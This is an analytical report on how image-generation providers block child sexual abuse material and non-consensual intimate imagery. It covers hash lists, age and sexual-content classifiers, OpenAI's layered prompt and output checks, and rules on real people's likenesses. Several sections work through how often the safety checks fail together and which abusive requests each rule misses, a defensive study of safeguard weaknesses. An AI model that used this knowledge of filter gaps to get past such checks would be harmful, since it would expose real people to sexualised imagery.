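A reviewer can't tell from a picture whether an adult consented to it, so NCII lists depend on reports from the people shown. StopNCII, run by the British charity SWGfL, lets them report an image without handing it over. *How StopNCII.org Works* explains that the person selects an intimate picture on their own phone or computer, which computes the hash and sends only that. The person then receives a case number and a PIN to follow the case.

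StopNCII then shares the hash with its partner companies, which include Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and Microsoft, according to the UN telecommunications agency ITU. SWGfL says that when an upload matches, the partner's moderators review the picture and act if it breaks the company's own rules, so removal isn't automatic. They need to check the picture because nobody at StopNCII has seen it, and a user could submit a harmless photograph by mistake or out of spite.

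NCMEC's Take It Down does the same for people under 18. TechSpot's *NCMEC unveils tool to help minors fight online spread of explicit images* notes that adults can also use it for pictures taken when they were minors. The device computes the hash and the image stays on it, so a teenager can act before an image has spread, without showing it to anyone.

Both services protect privacy much better than a system that asks victims to upload their pictures. But a perceptual hash still carries some information about the picture. A PDQ hash, for example, records the broad arrangement of light and dark. Someone who has the hash can also use it to confirm whether an image is the same picture. Organisations that hold lists of these hashes therefore have good reason to protect them, even though the lists contain no pictures.

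A victim also needs a copy of the picture to compute the hash. Engadget's *Google will upgrade its revenge porn defenses* points out that StopNCII can't help someone whose former partner has the only copy. A victim of nudification may not know that the generated image exists. The clothed photograph it was made from is unlikely to be on the list either, because StopNCII asks for intimate images.

### Which image services check uploads

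OpenAI has described its use of hash lists in more detail than most providers. In a letter to two US senators, Park (2024), OpenAI's head of policy for the United States and Canada, said the company used Safer to detect, review and report CSAM that users tried to upload to its image tools. In the first half of 2024, OpenAI reported 3,252 pieces of content to NCMEC and filed 947 reports. The letter doesn't separate hash matches from other detections, so these figures don't show how much matching contributed.

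OpenAI's CSAM scan also covers API traffic, including uploads from enterprise customers with special data retention terms. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews a newer monitoring system in which staff can't see an enterprise customer's content, with suspected CSAM still an exception. OpenAI's current documentation attributes detection to a "classifier" and doesn't mention Safer. Elsewhere, OpenAI has said it checks uploads to its products with both hash matching and Thorn's classifier. It probably uses both for API traffic too, but it hasn't said so explicitly.

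Park also provides the clearest evidence that an image API has used a list built by victims. According to the letter, OpenAI checked every image uploaded to any of its products against the hashes from Take It Down. But this check was not a fixed block, because OpenAI exempted customers who met "stringent requirements", which the letter didn't specify.

OpenAI's current documentation mentions neither Take It Down nor an exemption from scanning. The company may have dropped the exemption or may describe it only in private contracts. The letter also doesn't specify whether the exemption covered the Safer scan or only the Take It Down check.

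Take It Down covers pictures of people under 18, so it wouldn't help adult victims even if every provider checked all uploads against it. Adults would need a check against StopNCII, but none of the customer documentation compared in the previous section mentions one. Microsoft is a StopNCII partner, but the partnership concerns the spread of images on participating platforms and doesn't establish that Azure checks photographs customers send for editing.

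Human review is a likely obstacle. StopNCII expects a partner's moderators to look at each match, but many API customers have contracts that prevent the provider's staff from viewing their content. OpenAI documents an exception for suspected CSAM but none for NCII. However, a provider could refuse to edit a matching photograph without having staff look at it. If the entry was a mistake, someone would be unable to edit one picture, which is a small harm compared with sexualising a victim's photograph again.

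Anthropic's *CSAM Detection and Reporting* (2026) says the company computes a perceptual hash of each image sent to the Claude services it runs itself, checks the hash against NCMEC's list, and reports any match to NCMEC with information about the account. Anthropic also notifies the customer, who can contest the result. It doesn't say whether a match stops the request. A customer who buys Claude through Google's cloud has to rely on Google's separate CSAM classifier or on other checks.

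AWS gives hash matching only as an example of how Bedrock may detect CSAM, and doesn't identify the algorithm or the list. The video-generation company Runway says in *Our Approach to Child Safety* that it uses hash matching to clean its training data, but this doesn't show that it also checks uploads.

### Known images and new ones

On a file-sharing service, one entry on a hash list can block many uploads, because a person reviews an image once and the service can then stop each close copy. If most of the abuse images on a service are old ones still in circulation, a good list can catch a large share of them.

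Image generators receive some of the same files. OpenAI reports that users have uploaded CSAM and asked its models to describe it in detail. It says that matching and classification help it detect these uploads and prevent the model from complying. Matching can also stop someone from editing a known abuse image into a new one, and it identifies accounts that a provider should ban. Banning them may prevent other requests that no list would have caught.

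But most ways to generate an abusive image, such as from a written prompt or an ordinary photograph, don't involve a listed file. If 50 requests in a hypothetical set of 1,000 abusive ones included a listed image, a matcher that caught all 50 would still allow the other 950. Its recall would be 100% for known images but only 5% for abusive requests.

Checking the generated image against the same lists helps only a little. An output might match if it closely reproduces a listed picture, for example after a minor edit. A newly composed image has no entry, and adding one afterwards does little to stop the generator, which can return a different picture each time it receives the same prompt. The lists are better suited to file-sharing services, where copies of the same file recur.

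A provider can therefore make a fairly strong promise to refuse to process close copies of images on a particular list, as long as it checks every upload before generation, stops the request on a match and refuses uploads when the check is down. The promise has to allow for heavily altered copies and delays in updating the list. A hash list can't support a promise that the generator will never produce new CSAM or NCII, because it only covers images that already exist.

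## Classifiers that detect sexualised minors in prompts, uploads and outputs

Hash lists can't stop a newly generated abusive image, so a provider needs a classifier that can score a picture or prompt nobody has seen before.

To detect CSAM, a system has to determine both whether the content is sexual and whether the person in it is under 18. Some classifiers do both at once. A provider can also combine a general filter for sexual content with a separate age estimate.

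### Tools for finding uncatalogued CSAM

OpenAI points developers to two outside suppliers of classifiers for CSAM that is not on any list of known material. Thorn's classifiers look for CSAM in images and videos and for signs of exploitation in text. Google's Content Safety API ranks images and videos for human review, placing files that are more likely to be CSAM higher.

A ranking helps moderators with a long queue decide which files to open first. An image API, however, has to return or withhold each picture while the user waits, so the provider must choose a score at which to block and accept the resulting mistakes.

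Google has offered its child safety tools free to partners since 2014. According to Google's *Progress update* (2025), companies including Snap and Adobe use them, and partners check billions of files a month. Since October 2024, partners that can't send Google an image have been able to send "semantic data" computed from it instead. Google also uses machine learning to detect prompts and uploads used to seek abusive material in its own generative products. It reports that hash matching found more than 600 instances of apparent CSAM uploaded to those products as prompts in 2024, but gives no comparable number for its classifiers.

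Neither OpenAI's guide nor Google's update gives the recall or precision of these tools. Developers can't easily measure either figure themselves, because that would require abuse images, which are illegal for most companies to hold.

When OpenAI added image generation to GPT-4o in March 2025, it published a system card, which describes a model's risks and safeguards. In this *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), the company says it ran Thorn's classifier on both uploads and generated images. It also says it scanned all inputs and outputs for CSAM, for API and enterprise customers as well as users of its own apps.

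This is better evidence of a fixed block on generated images than OpenAI's data retention rules, which mention only uploads, but it is older. OpenAI's September 2025 account of its child safety work mentions Thorn's classifier only for uploaded content, and OpenAI's newer system cards describe one of the company's own models as the check on outputs.

### A score of zero from the free moderation endpoint

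Developers can also use OpenAI's free moderation endpoint to score content in their own products, but its `sexual/minors` category works only on text. According to OpenAI's *Moderation*, the endpoint returns a score of 0 in that category for an image sent without text, which could mislead developers.

A zero here means that the endpoint didn't check. A separate field lists the types of input each score applies to. In OpenAI's example, a frame from a war film, the `sexual/minors` score is about 0.00000016 and its list of input types is empty. Software that reads only the score would treat an unchecked picture as safe.

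The endpoint's general `sexual` category covers images. A developer who wants no sexual images can block any that score high in this category, which stops many abusive images of minors without estimating anyone's age. Developers who allow adult nudity can't do this and need a dedicated CSAM classifier.

### OpenAI's three layers

OpenAI has published more about its image safeguards than most providers. Its system cards for ChatGPT Images 2.0 (April 2026) and 2.5 (September 2026) describe the same three layers of safeguards.

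The first is the prompt check, which can refuse a request before it reaches the image model. OpenAI used safety classifiers for this in version 2.0 and a language model in version 2.5, as described in the first section.

The second layer is a "safety reasoning model", which OpenAI trained to reason about its content policies. It checks all text and images sent to the generator, and generation stops if it finds a violation. In the third layer, the same model checks the finished picture before the user sees it.

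A reasoning model is better than a conventional classifier at checking edits because it can assess the request and the photograph together. OpenAI has also seen users try to get its models to produce sexual role-play or stories about minors, and says it uses context-aware classifiers to counter this. Its staff review content only after a classifier flags it.

The same model checks uploads and outputs, so a type of image that it misclassifies in an upload may also go undetected in an output. The three layers therefore offer less protection than three independent systems would.

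### How often two checks miss the same image

OpenAI's test of Images 2.0 shows how much two checks can overlap. As the first section described, an automated grader found 685 violating images among the results of 3,112 adversarial prompts. The grader judged each image ten times and OpenAI used the consensus. The company then counted how many of the 685 the prompt check and the image check would each have caught. Its published totals are enough to fill in the whole table:

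| | Prompt check caught | Prompt check missed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image check caught | 469 | 129 | 598 |
| Image check missed | 60 | 27 | 87 |
| Total | 529 | 156 | 685 |

The prompt check added 60 catches to the image check's 598, and 27 images got past both. If the two checks made their mistakes independently, the expected number of shared misses would be the product of their miss rates multiplied by the number of images:

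```
(87 / 685) × (156 / 685) × 685 ≈ 20
```

The prompt check caught 77% of all the violating images but only 69% of those that the image check had missed. As a result, about a third more violating images got past both checks than if the prompt check had caught 77% of the missed images too.

The evidence for this overlap is modest, since independent errors would produce a gap this large by chance about one time in 20. The overlap almost disappears in the model's "thinking" mode, where 58 of the 464 violating images got past both checks, compared with about 56 expected if the errors were independent.

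Some overlap would still be unsurprising, because a request near the edge of a policy is likely to lead to an image near the edge, and such cases may be hard for both checks to classify. The grader can also create apparent overlap by marking a harmless image as a violation. If both checks correctly allow that image, OpenAI's method counts it as a shared miss.

A provider that estimates its overall miss rate by multiplying the miss rates of its layers may therefore get a figure that is too low. It has to test the layers together, as OpenAI did. But OpenAI's figures combine all categories, including violence and sexual content, so they don't show how much the checks overlap on images of minors.

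### Sexual content in Images 2.5

For the next version, OpenAI broke down its results by policy area. It compared the two models in the 2.5 series, Sunburst and Flare, with Images 2.0. The table gives the outcomes for adversarial prompts in the sexual category.

| Model | Safe image | Blocked | Unsafe image shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images 2.0 | 10.4% | 87.6% | 2.07% |
| Images 2.5 Flare | 14.5% | 84.5% | 1.04% |
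| Images 2.5 Sunburst | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% |

Sunburst's apparent fourfold improvement in failure rate may reflect a difference of only three images. OpenAI doesn't state how many prompts were in this category, but the smallest set that produces all these percentages has 193. In a set of that size, the three models would have shown four, two and one unsafe images. One failure is then compatible with a true rate of nearly 3%, and four failures with a true rate of about 0.6%. OpenAI notes that none of the differences in unsafe images shown is statistically significant.

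The other columns show that the system relies on blocking much more for sexual content than for hateful content. Of the hateful-content prompts given to Sunburst, 87.7% ended in a safe image and 11.9% in a block. For sexual content, the proportions were roughly reversed. There is little evidence that the image model would produce safe images from sexual requests if the checks failed.

OpenAI gives no separate figure for minors. The sexual category could consist mostly of prompts about adults, and a system could do better or worse on those about minors. OpenAI says it runs "multiple evaluation stacks for higher-risk categories around minors", but neither card includes the results.

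Google has also tested at scale without publishing a failure rate. It developed over 19,000 adversarial prompts on child safety, covering text as well as images, and used them in 2024 to evaluate more than 700,000 model responses. Testing on that scale is suitable for measuring rare failures. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 1,000 prompts succeed, a tester needs to try about 3,000 varied prompts and have none succeed. A set of 193 prompts is far too small to show this, even if none succeed.

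OpenAI also doesn't report separate results for API requests with `moderation` set to `low`, so a customer can't tell from the card how the looser setting affects the reported rates.

### Estimating age from a photograph

OpenAI's March 2025 card gives the most detailed public figures on age. These figures describe an older system, and OpenAI's two newer cards contain no equivalent figures.

OpenAI built a classifier that sorted each uploaded image into one of three groups: no photorealistic person, photorealistic adult or photorealistic child. It was meant to label a photograph "child" if the photograph showed both an adult and a child. OpenAI adapted it from a classifier it had made for its video generator, Sora, and tuned it to count ambiguous cases as children.

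OpenAI tested it on nearly 4,000 images, including 1,113 of photorealistic children. For that group it reported a recall of 0.97 and a precision of 0.80, from which the approximate number of errors follows:

```
Children labelled "child"      0.97 × 1,113   ≈ 1,080
Children missed                1,113 − 1,080  ≈    33
All images labelled "child"    1,080 / 0.80   ≈ 1,350
Wrongly labelled "child"       1,350 − 1,080  ≈   270
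```

The classifier made about eight times as many false alarms as misses, as one would expect from the way OpenAI tuned it.

Most of the false alarms were photorealistic images of adults, judging by the other figures in the card. The classifier correctly labelled 77.6% of the 919 images in that group, which leaves about 206 errors. It rarely failed to detect a person in a photograph, so most of those errors must have been adults labelled as children, roughly 200 or about one in five. The remaining 70 or so false alarms were drawings or other pictures that weren't photorealistic.

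The precision of 0.80 also depends on the test set, in which children outnumbered adults. If users of a photo app uploaded pictures of 950 adults and 50 children, the classifier would, at the same error rates, flag about 48 of the children and 190 of the adults, so its precision would fall to about 20%. The real figure could be higher if OpenAI chose young-looking adults for its test set, but the card doesn't describe how the company selected the images.

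The classifier judged whether a photograph showed a child, and OpenAI used the answer to decide whether to allow an edit. These results don't measure how well OpenAI detected CSAM. The system's other checks, including one for generated sexual content involving minors, would still have covered the 33 children the classifier missed.

### The ban on editing photographs of children

When GPT-4o image generation launched, OpenAI didn't allow users to edit uploaded photographs of children. Users could still generate realistic pictures of children from a written prompt, provided the result complied with OpenAI's other rules. The company said it would consider whether it could safely allow edits later.

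The ban blocked harmless edits, such as a parent removing a stranger from the background of a holiday picture. But it had a large advantage as a safeguard, because the system only had to detect a child, not decide whether an edit was sexual. In *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, OpenAI's Joanne Jang describes this as a general preference at the company, which chose the stronger protection whenever a decision involved younger users.

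OpenAI has since relaxed its approach in at least one product. Its *Creating with Sora safely* (2026) describes letting Sora users make videos from photographs of real people. OpenAI accepted pictures of children and of people who looked young, with stricter moderation and tighter limits on what users could make from them. It closed the Sora product in April 2026.

The position for still images is less clear. The system cards for Images 2.0 and 2.5 don't repeat the ban. OpenAI's *Images in ChatGPT*, a help page updated in September 2026, says users can upload an image and describe the changes they want, with no exception for photographs of children. OpenAI may have lifted the ban, or it may still enforce it without mentioning it in these documents.

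If OpenAI has lifted the ban, abusive edits have become harder to block. Under the ban, the system only had to recognise a child to stop an edit. Without it, the system must also judge whether the requested change is sexual, and an error in either judgement could let an abusive edit through.

### What an adult setting does to the age check

The same problem arises when a provider allows adult nudity. As the section on settings explained, a general sexual-content filter catches some abusive images that a CSAM block misses. If that block relies on estimating age, allowing nudity leaves the age estimate as the only check.

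Suppose, for illustration, that an image model with no filters would produce 10,000 sexual images in a month, 9,900 of adults and 100 of minors. The nudity filter catches 95% of sexual images, whatever the person's age. The age check recognises 97% of the minors and mistakes 20% of the adults for minors. The age check's rates are close to those of OpenAI's 2025 classifier, which dealt with ordinary uploads and might do better or worse on generated sexual images.

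With nudity blocked, the filter misses five of the 100 images of minors. The age check then misses 3% of those five, so the service returns 0.15 images a month on average, or about one every seven months. With the adult setting on, the age check has to deal with all 100 by itself and misses three. The number of abusive images that reach users is 20 times higher, although nobody has changed the age check:

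```
Nudity blocked:   100 × 0.05 × 0.03 = 0.15
Adult setting:    100 × 0.03        = 3
```

This assumes that the nudity filter and the age check make independent mistakes. If they tend to miss the same images, the filter might catch only 80% of those the age check misses. The service would then return 0.6 images a month with nudity blocked. The adult setting would multiply that by five instead of 20, but only because the default setting would already be less safe.

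The provider can compensate by making the age check stricter, for example by releasing a sexual image only when the check rates the person as very likely to be an adult. Suppose this raises recall to 99% but makes the check reject 40% of adults.

| | Nudity blocked | Adult setting | Adult setting, stricter age check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images of minors returned, out of 100 | 0.15 | 3 | 1 |
| Images of adults refused, out of 9,900 | 9,504 | 1,980 | 3,960 |

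Even the stricter check lets through more than six times as many images of minors as the original combination. Without the nudity filter, the check would need a recall of 99.85% to match the default. The adult setting might also attract more people who want sexual images, including some who want images of minors, which would increase the absolute numbers further.

### Young-looking adults and drawn characters

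Most of the extra refusals from a stricter age check would affect adults who look young. OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that its classifier might flag such adults as children. This is an irritation when it only blocks an edit to a holiday photograph. On a service with an adult setting, the provider would repeatedly treat lawful pictures of these people as suspected child abuse, and they couldn't prevent this by rewording the prompt.

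For a real adult, a provider could in principle accept separate proof of age. For a wholly generated person, the only evidence is the written description and the figure's appearance, which may disagree. The cautious rule is to block a sexual image if either indicates a minor. The rule applies to a childlike figure even when the prompt says it is an adult, and to a request for a child even when the figure looks older. It also causes more false refusals, because a mistaken finding from either one is enough to block the image.

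Drawings are even harder to classify. OpenAI's 2025 age classifier put every picture without a photorealistic person into one group, so a cartoon of a child got the same label as a landscape. OpenAI's separate classifier for sexual content involving minors may have covered drawings, since the company said it applied to "any generated sexual content that involves minors", but the card gives no accuracy figure for it.

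The usual signs of age are also less reliable in drawings. Some styles give adult characters large eyes, small faces and slight bodies, and a character's official age may not match the way an artist draws them. Appearance is the better basis for a fixed block, because a system can apply it to every image without relying on information that isn't in the picture. This will block some characters whose creators intended them as adults.

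A company that treats drawn abuse material as reportable, as Google does, needs a classifier that works on drawings. Neither Google nor OpenAI has published results for one.

### What false refusals cost

In OpenAI's 2025 tests, letting the chat model refuse requests as well as checking prompts and outputs improved safety slightly but caused more wrongful refusals. On 364 prompts about erotic content that human testers had written, the prompt and output checks alone avoided unsafe results 97.1% of the time and wrongful refusals 91.2% of the time. With chat model refusals added, these scores were 97.9% and 88.4%. On 927 machine-written prompts, the safety score rose by 0.2 percentage points and the score for avoiding wrongful refusals fell by 1.6 points.

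Such prompts overstate how often ordinary users are wrongly refused, because testers write them to probe the edges of the rules. On prompts based on real-world use, across all safety categories, OpenAI's full system avoided wrongful refusals 99.3% of the time. It also avoided unsafe results less often than on the testers' prompts, at 93.2%, so the low rate of wrongful refusals isn't simply evidence of a better-tuned system.

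For CSAM, a provider has good reason to accept many more false refusals than it would for violence or political satire. A swimwear shop that can't generate a catalogue picture can hire a photographer. But a strict filter also obstructs some people with more serious needs, such as a paediatrician who wants an illustration of a rash or a charity that teaches children about abuse. A classifier that distinguishes nudity from sexual content would serve these users better than one that treats every undressed child as a violation.

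Reporting someone calls for stronger evidence than refusing an image (see the first section). In the adult-setting example, the age check flags 97 images of minors and 1,980 images of adults, so fewer than 5% of its flags are correct. Refusing all 2,077 images may be defensible, but reporting them all to NCMEC would make the 97 real cases hard to find among the false ones. OpenAI recommends that developers have people review high-confidence or high-severity signals.

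## Blocking sexual images of real people who have not consented

No classifier can detect whether an adult consented to a picture, so providers block non-consensual intimate imagery with rules based on what a system can observe. They can ban all sexual images, refuse sexual edits of photographs of people, refuse to depict public figures, or require people to verify and license their own likeness. None of these rules measures consent directly, so each blocks some lawful images and misses some abusive ones.

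### Banning all sexual images

Google's policy for its image models forbids non-consensual intimate imagery and, separately, anything sexually explicit. A filter that enforces the broader rule doesn't have to identify the person in the picture, so it protects private people as well as film stars, even if the victim never learns that someone uploaded her photograph.

The ban misses pictures that the filter wrongly scores as harmless and pictures that humiliate someone without being explicit. It also blocks a lot of lawful work, such as a performer generating explicit publicity pictures of herself or a painter generating a nude figure to draw from.

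OpenAI had a similar pair of rules when it launched GPT-4o image generation in March 2025. It aimed to prevent erotic imagery in general, and said it had "heightened safeguards" against NCII and sexual deepfakes, but did not explain what they were. The large providers document no adult tier for images, so their general limits on sexual content probably stop most of the NCII requests they receive.

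### Refusing sexual edits of photographs

Under a narrower rule, the provider refuses any sexual edit of an uploaded photograph of a person but allows sexual images of invented adults. The system has to detect a person in the upload and judge whether the edit is sexual, but it doesn't have to identify anyone. That makes the rule suitable for protecting private people, who are easy targets. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) notes that a user of a nudification app needs only a few minutes and one picture of someone, such as a yearbook photograph or a social media post.

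Detecting a person is probably the easier part. The age classifier that OpenAI built for GPT-4o also had to decide whether an upload contained a photorealistic person at all. On 2,033 images that did, OpenAI reported a recall of 0.99 and a precision of 0.905:

```
People detected                  0.99 × 2,033     ≈ 2,013
People missed                    2,033 − 2,013    ≈    20
All images labelled "person"     2,013 / 0.905    ≈ 2,224
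Wrongly labelled "person"        2,224 − 2,013    ≈   211
```

The roughly 211 false alarms would do little harm under this rule, because each would matter only if a user wanted a sexual edit of a drawing or painting that looked like a photograph. The 20 misses are more serious. However, OpenAI used the classifier to find children, so its results could differ on adults' photographs in an adult service.

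The rule stops a woman from retouching her own nude photographs, and a photographer from editing pictures for a lingerie campaign with the model's written consent. It also blocks edits of an uploaded picture of an invented person if the picture looks real. It does not cover requests that come without a photograph.

This rule matters more as image editing improves. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) advertises a model better at preserving the subjects of reference photographs and following instructions over several rounds of edits. This is useful for editing family portraits, but it would also make the victim of an abusive edit more recognisable. In the model's system card, OpenAI lists more convincing sexual deepfakes among the risks of the model's greater realism.

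### Recognising public figures

An image model can depict a real person from text alone if it has learned what that person looks like. In 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4o could often do this for public figures. A provider can look for well-known names in the prompt, or compare faces in uploads and outputs with reference pictures.

Google's celebrity filter checks both prompts and generated images, but it applies only to photorealistic depictions. It therefore does not block political cartoons, and the relevant check on a sexual drawing of a politician is the sexual-content filter.

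OpenAI tried to prevent its older DALL·E models from generating any images of public figures, which also ruled out satire and history lessons. With GPT-4o, it allowed images of adult public figures unless they opted out, and applied the same limits as for edits of people's photographs, including the limit on erotic content. An opt-out is reasonable for satire but would be a poor safeguard against sexual images, since a person would have to know about the risk and ask for protection in advance.

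Public figures need protection. Ding and colleagues cite a 2024 investigation by the American Sunlight Project, which found tens of thousands of AI-generated intimate images of 26 members of the US Congress, 25 of them women. Many legislators are much less recognisable than film stars, and a provider that lists only entertainers will miss them.

A list of real people to block, however long, won't include most private people, who are often the targets of nudification. To recognise everyone, a provider would have to collect images of nearly everyone's face, which would itself be a serious intrusion. StopNCII's lists don't solve this because they identify particular pictures, not the people in them. Name checks also cause false refusals, for instance when an office worker shares a name with an actor.

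### Verified likeness in Sora

OpenAI's video app, Sora, let users license their likenesses. MacRumors' *OpenAI Discontinuing Sora AI Video App* (2026) describes how users uploaded a short video of themselves, called a "cameo", and could let other people generate videos with it. OpenAI later renamed cameos "characters".

According to OpenAI, only a character's owner could decide who used it, and the owner could withdraw permission at any time. Owners could see every video that included their character, even other users' drafts, and delete or report it. They could also turn on stricter limits, for example on major changes to their appearance or on embarrassing situations.

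Requiring a recording of the depicted person's face and voice is much closer to requiring consent than any of the other rules, because the permission comes from that person. It blocks unauthorized use of both private people's and celebrities' likenesses, provided the system has no other way to depict a real person's face. It also excludes people who would agree to an image but don't want to give a company such a recording.

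Sora also let users make videos from uploaded photographs. OpenAI asked these users to attest that everyone shown had consented. An abuser can easily make a false attestation, so OpenAI was sensible to set stricter limits on these videos than on videos with characters.

Permission to use a person's likeness also doesn't cover every use of it. Creative Bloq's *What does OpenAI's Sora shutdown mean for the future of AI video?* quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, claiming to be surprised that people "don't want their cameo to say offensive things". On Sora, people could delete a draft that used their likeness only after another user had made it. An adult service would need separate permission for sexual images, and preferably the depicted person's approval of each image before anyone else sees it.

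Dead people cannot enrol. Sora was supposed to exclude public figures who hadn't opted in, but iAfrica's *OpenAI Shuts Down Sora Social App After Six Months* reports that users easily got around this. After deepfakes of Martin Luther King Jr. and Robin Williams appeared, their daughters publicly asked people to stop. NPR's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora* (2026) reports that OpenAI responded only after an outcry from family estates and an actors' union.

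OpenAI blocked sexual material in Sora for everyone, so it never tested using verified likenesses to permit consensual sexual images before it closed the product. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reported on 24 March that OpenAI would shut down the app, the website and the API. A notice on OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025) gives 26 April as the product's end date, and *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* gave 24 September as the closing date for the API.

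Sora may return in another form. PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s Video Model Sora Could Get a Second Act* (2026) relays an October report that OpenAI was discussing access to the model with a film startup, but doesn't mention verified likenesses. OpenAI's Images 2.5 system card describes no equivalent for still images.

### Text prompts, photographs and private people

The table shows which requests for an explicit image each rule would stop if it worked perfectly. The last column assumes the provider accepts photographs of people only if they match a verified likeness whose owner has permitted that use.

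| Request | Ban on all sexual images | No sexual edits of photographs | Public-figure check | Verified likeness required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrity, named in text | Stops it | Doesn't apply | Stops it | Stops it if the system recognises the name or face |
| Celebrity, from a photograph | Stops it | Stops it | Stops it | Stops it |
| Private person, described in text | Stops it | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply |
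| Private person, from a photograph | Stops it | Stops it | Doesn't apply | Stops it |

Only the complete ban covers every row of the table, but text descriptions of private people are a smaller problem than it suggests. A model that has never learned a particular accountant's face can only draw someone who fits a description of her. The result could still resemble her, but most of the risk to private people comes from photographs, which supply the likeness that the model lacks.

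A provider that offers only text-to-image generation can therefore concentrate on people whose likenesses its model can already reproduce. Once the provider accepts image uploads, anyone with a photograph online is a potential victim, and a celebrity filter that was fairly adequate before provides only a small part of the protection needed.

### What an adult setting does to NCII protection

A customer who loosens a general sexual-content filter also loosens the protection against NCII, as described in the section on settings. An example shows how much of that protection checks for real people can restore.

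As an example with invented figures, suppose a service receives 1,000 requests a month for explicit images of real people who haven't consented. In 800 of them the user uploads a photograph of a private person, in 100 the user uploads a photograph of a celebrity, and in 100 the user names a celebrity in text. The nudity filter catches 95% of explicit images, and a celebrity check, which is always on, catches 90% of celebrities. Their errors are independent.

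If the provider introduces an adult setting, it can rely on the celebrity check alone or also refuse sexual edits of photographs. Refusing those edits requires a person detector, and the nudity filter is still needed to check the result. If the detector finds 99% of the people in photographs, as OpenAI's did in 2025, the two together catch 0.99 × 0.95, or about 94%, of the abusive edits. The table shows how many abusive images would reach users.

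| Request | Nudity banned | Adult setting, celebrity check only | Adult setting, sexual edits of photographs refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private person, photograph (800) | 40 | 800 | 47.6 |
| Celebrity, photograph (100) | 0.5 | 10 | 0.6 |
| Celebrity, text (100) | 0.5 | 10 | 10 |
| Total (1,000) | 41 | 820 | 58.2 |

If the celebrity check is the only safeguard, the adult setting multiplies failures by 20, and nearly all of the additional victims are private people. Refusing sexual edits of photographs reverses most of that increase. This result depends heavily on the person detector, and if it found only 90% of people, private victims would rise from about 48 to 116.

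An adult-content setting weakens protection against NCII less than it weakens protection against CSAM, which then depends on the age check alone. The provider can keep the nudity filter on whenever someone uploads a photograph of a person, and turn it off only for images of invented adults. Like any fixed block, this rule has to be separate from the threshold the customer sets.

A customer may argue that everyone in its photographs has signed a consent form. The provider could make an exception for that customer, but the block would then no longer be fixed, and it would depend on the customer checking the forms. A safer exception would apply to one verified person at a time.

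### Swimwear, underwear and suggestive poses

The calculation above counts only explicit images. Ding and colleagues cite *WIRED*'s finding that people had used ChatGPT and Gemini to strip women in photographs down to bikinis. Users of xAI's Grok made sexualised images of women on a much larger scale, as a later section describes.

A picture of a woman in a bikini isn't explicit, and a nudity filter that blocked every such picture would be useless to a travel agency or a swimwear shop. Suppose one user uploads a beach photograph and asks for a bluer sky, while another uploads a colleague's staff portrait and asks for a bikini. The two finished pictures could look almost the same, even though only the second edit removed someone's clothes.

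The system can separate these cases if it compares the upload with the result. A useful rule would be to refuse any edit that leaves a real person wearing noticeably less than in the original photograph. OpenAI already analyses the photograph and the prompt together, so it has the necessary inputs, but it hasn't published such a rule. The main drawback would be for clothes shops that let customers try on swimwear or underwear virtually. They could ask for a verified likeness, or show the clothes on an invented model.

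Comparing clothing doesn't help when an edit changes only the pose, because a fully dressed person can still be shown in a clearly sexual position. The provider then has to use a model to judge whether the edit sexualises the person. That question is vaguer, so the model will miss more sexualised edits and block more harmless ones. A strict filter would block some ordinary yoga and dance images.

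Sora's optional limit on "embarrassing situations" addressed the harm more directly than a nudity threshold does, because an image can humiliate someone who is clothed. But only people who had enrolled could turn it on. For everyone else, the provider has to choose a default, and the cautious choice is to treat sexualised edits of strangers' photographs as NCII even when they show no nudity.

Animation adds another difficulty because the movement may be sexual even if every frame would pass a check for still images. OpenAI's newest image model can make short animated GIFs, according to the company's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026). Arab48's *تشات جي بي تي" يحصل على أدوات جديدة لإنشاء الصور المتحركة وتحريرها* (2026), an Arabic news report, says that OpenAI added controls for GIFs, some stricter than those for still images, and acknowledged that violations arising from motion remain hard to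 detect.

### Which published figures cover NCII

OpenAI publishes more test results for image generation than most providers, but its system cards for GPT-4o image generation, Images 2.0 and Images 2.5 contain no figure for NCII alone. Google's list of image filter codes gives no error rates for any category.

The closest historical figures are for erotic content in GPT-4o. The previous section gave the results for prompts written by human testers. On machine-written prompts, OpenAI reported that the full system avoided unsafe results 99.2% of the time. The category covered erotic images of every kind, so a system could get these scores by reliably refusing explicit pictures of invented people while doing much worse on subtle edits of real photographs.

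The Images 2.5 card is also hard to interpret, because OpenAI doesn't explain whether a sexual deepfake counts as "sexual", the category covered in the previous section, or as "other". The "other" category includes "fabricated or compromising depictions of real people", religious satire and attempts to get around the safeguards. In that category, 1.64% of the adversarial prompts led to an unsafe image with the Sunburst model and 1.53% with Flare.

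For Images 2.6, Arab48 gives only overall results. Of 3,077 difficult prompts, 1.72% led to an unblocked violation with Sunburst and 2.14% with Flare. OpenAI found no statistically significant overall difference from version 2.5, and cautioned that these rates don't measure how often violations reach actual users.

A provider could measure how well it blocks NCII more easily than how well it blocks CSAM, because it could test with photographs of consenting adult volunteers. The test would measure how often the system refuses to sexualise a real person's photograph. The provider should report results for bikini and underwear edits separately from nudity, and for private people separately from celebrities, since a good average could hide a complete failure in one of these groups.

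### The argument over consensual adult images

The first argument for banning all sexual images is that wrongly allowing an abusive image harms someone who never used the service and may not know it exists, while wrongly refusing a lawful nude deprives a customer of a picture. The ban also requires no list of faces or proof of identity. Ding and colleagues report that advocates see more non-consensual intimate imagery as a predictable result of the "spicy" and "erotica" modes AI companies have begun to add to their chatbots.

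Supporters of adult tiers can reply that a ban on explicit images treats a whole category of lawful images as abuse to stop the abusive part. Most of the protection against photograph-based NCII in the example above came from refusing sexual edits of real people's photographs, and a provider can refuse those edits and still allow sexual images of invented adults. A ban may also push some lawful users towards open-weight models, where no provider checks what they generate. By itself, a ban on explicit images also doesn't stop a man from editing a colleague's photograph to show her in a bikini, because the result isn't explicit.

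The case for allowing sexual images of adults is that adults may lawfully make and enjoy them, and that artists, performers and sex educators have professional reasons to want them. An image of an invented adult needs nobody's consent, and if an image shows the customer, verifying that the likeness is hers could in principle establish that she agreed.

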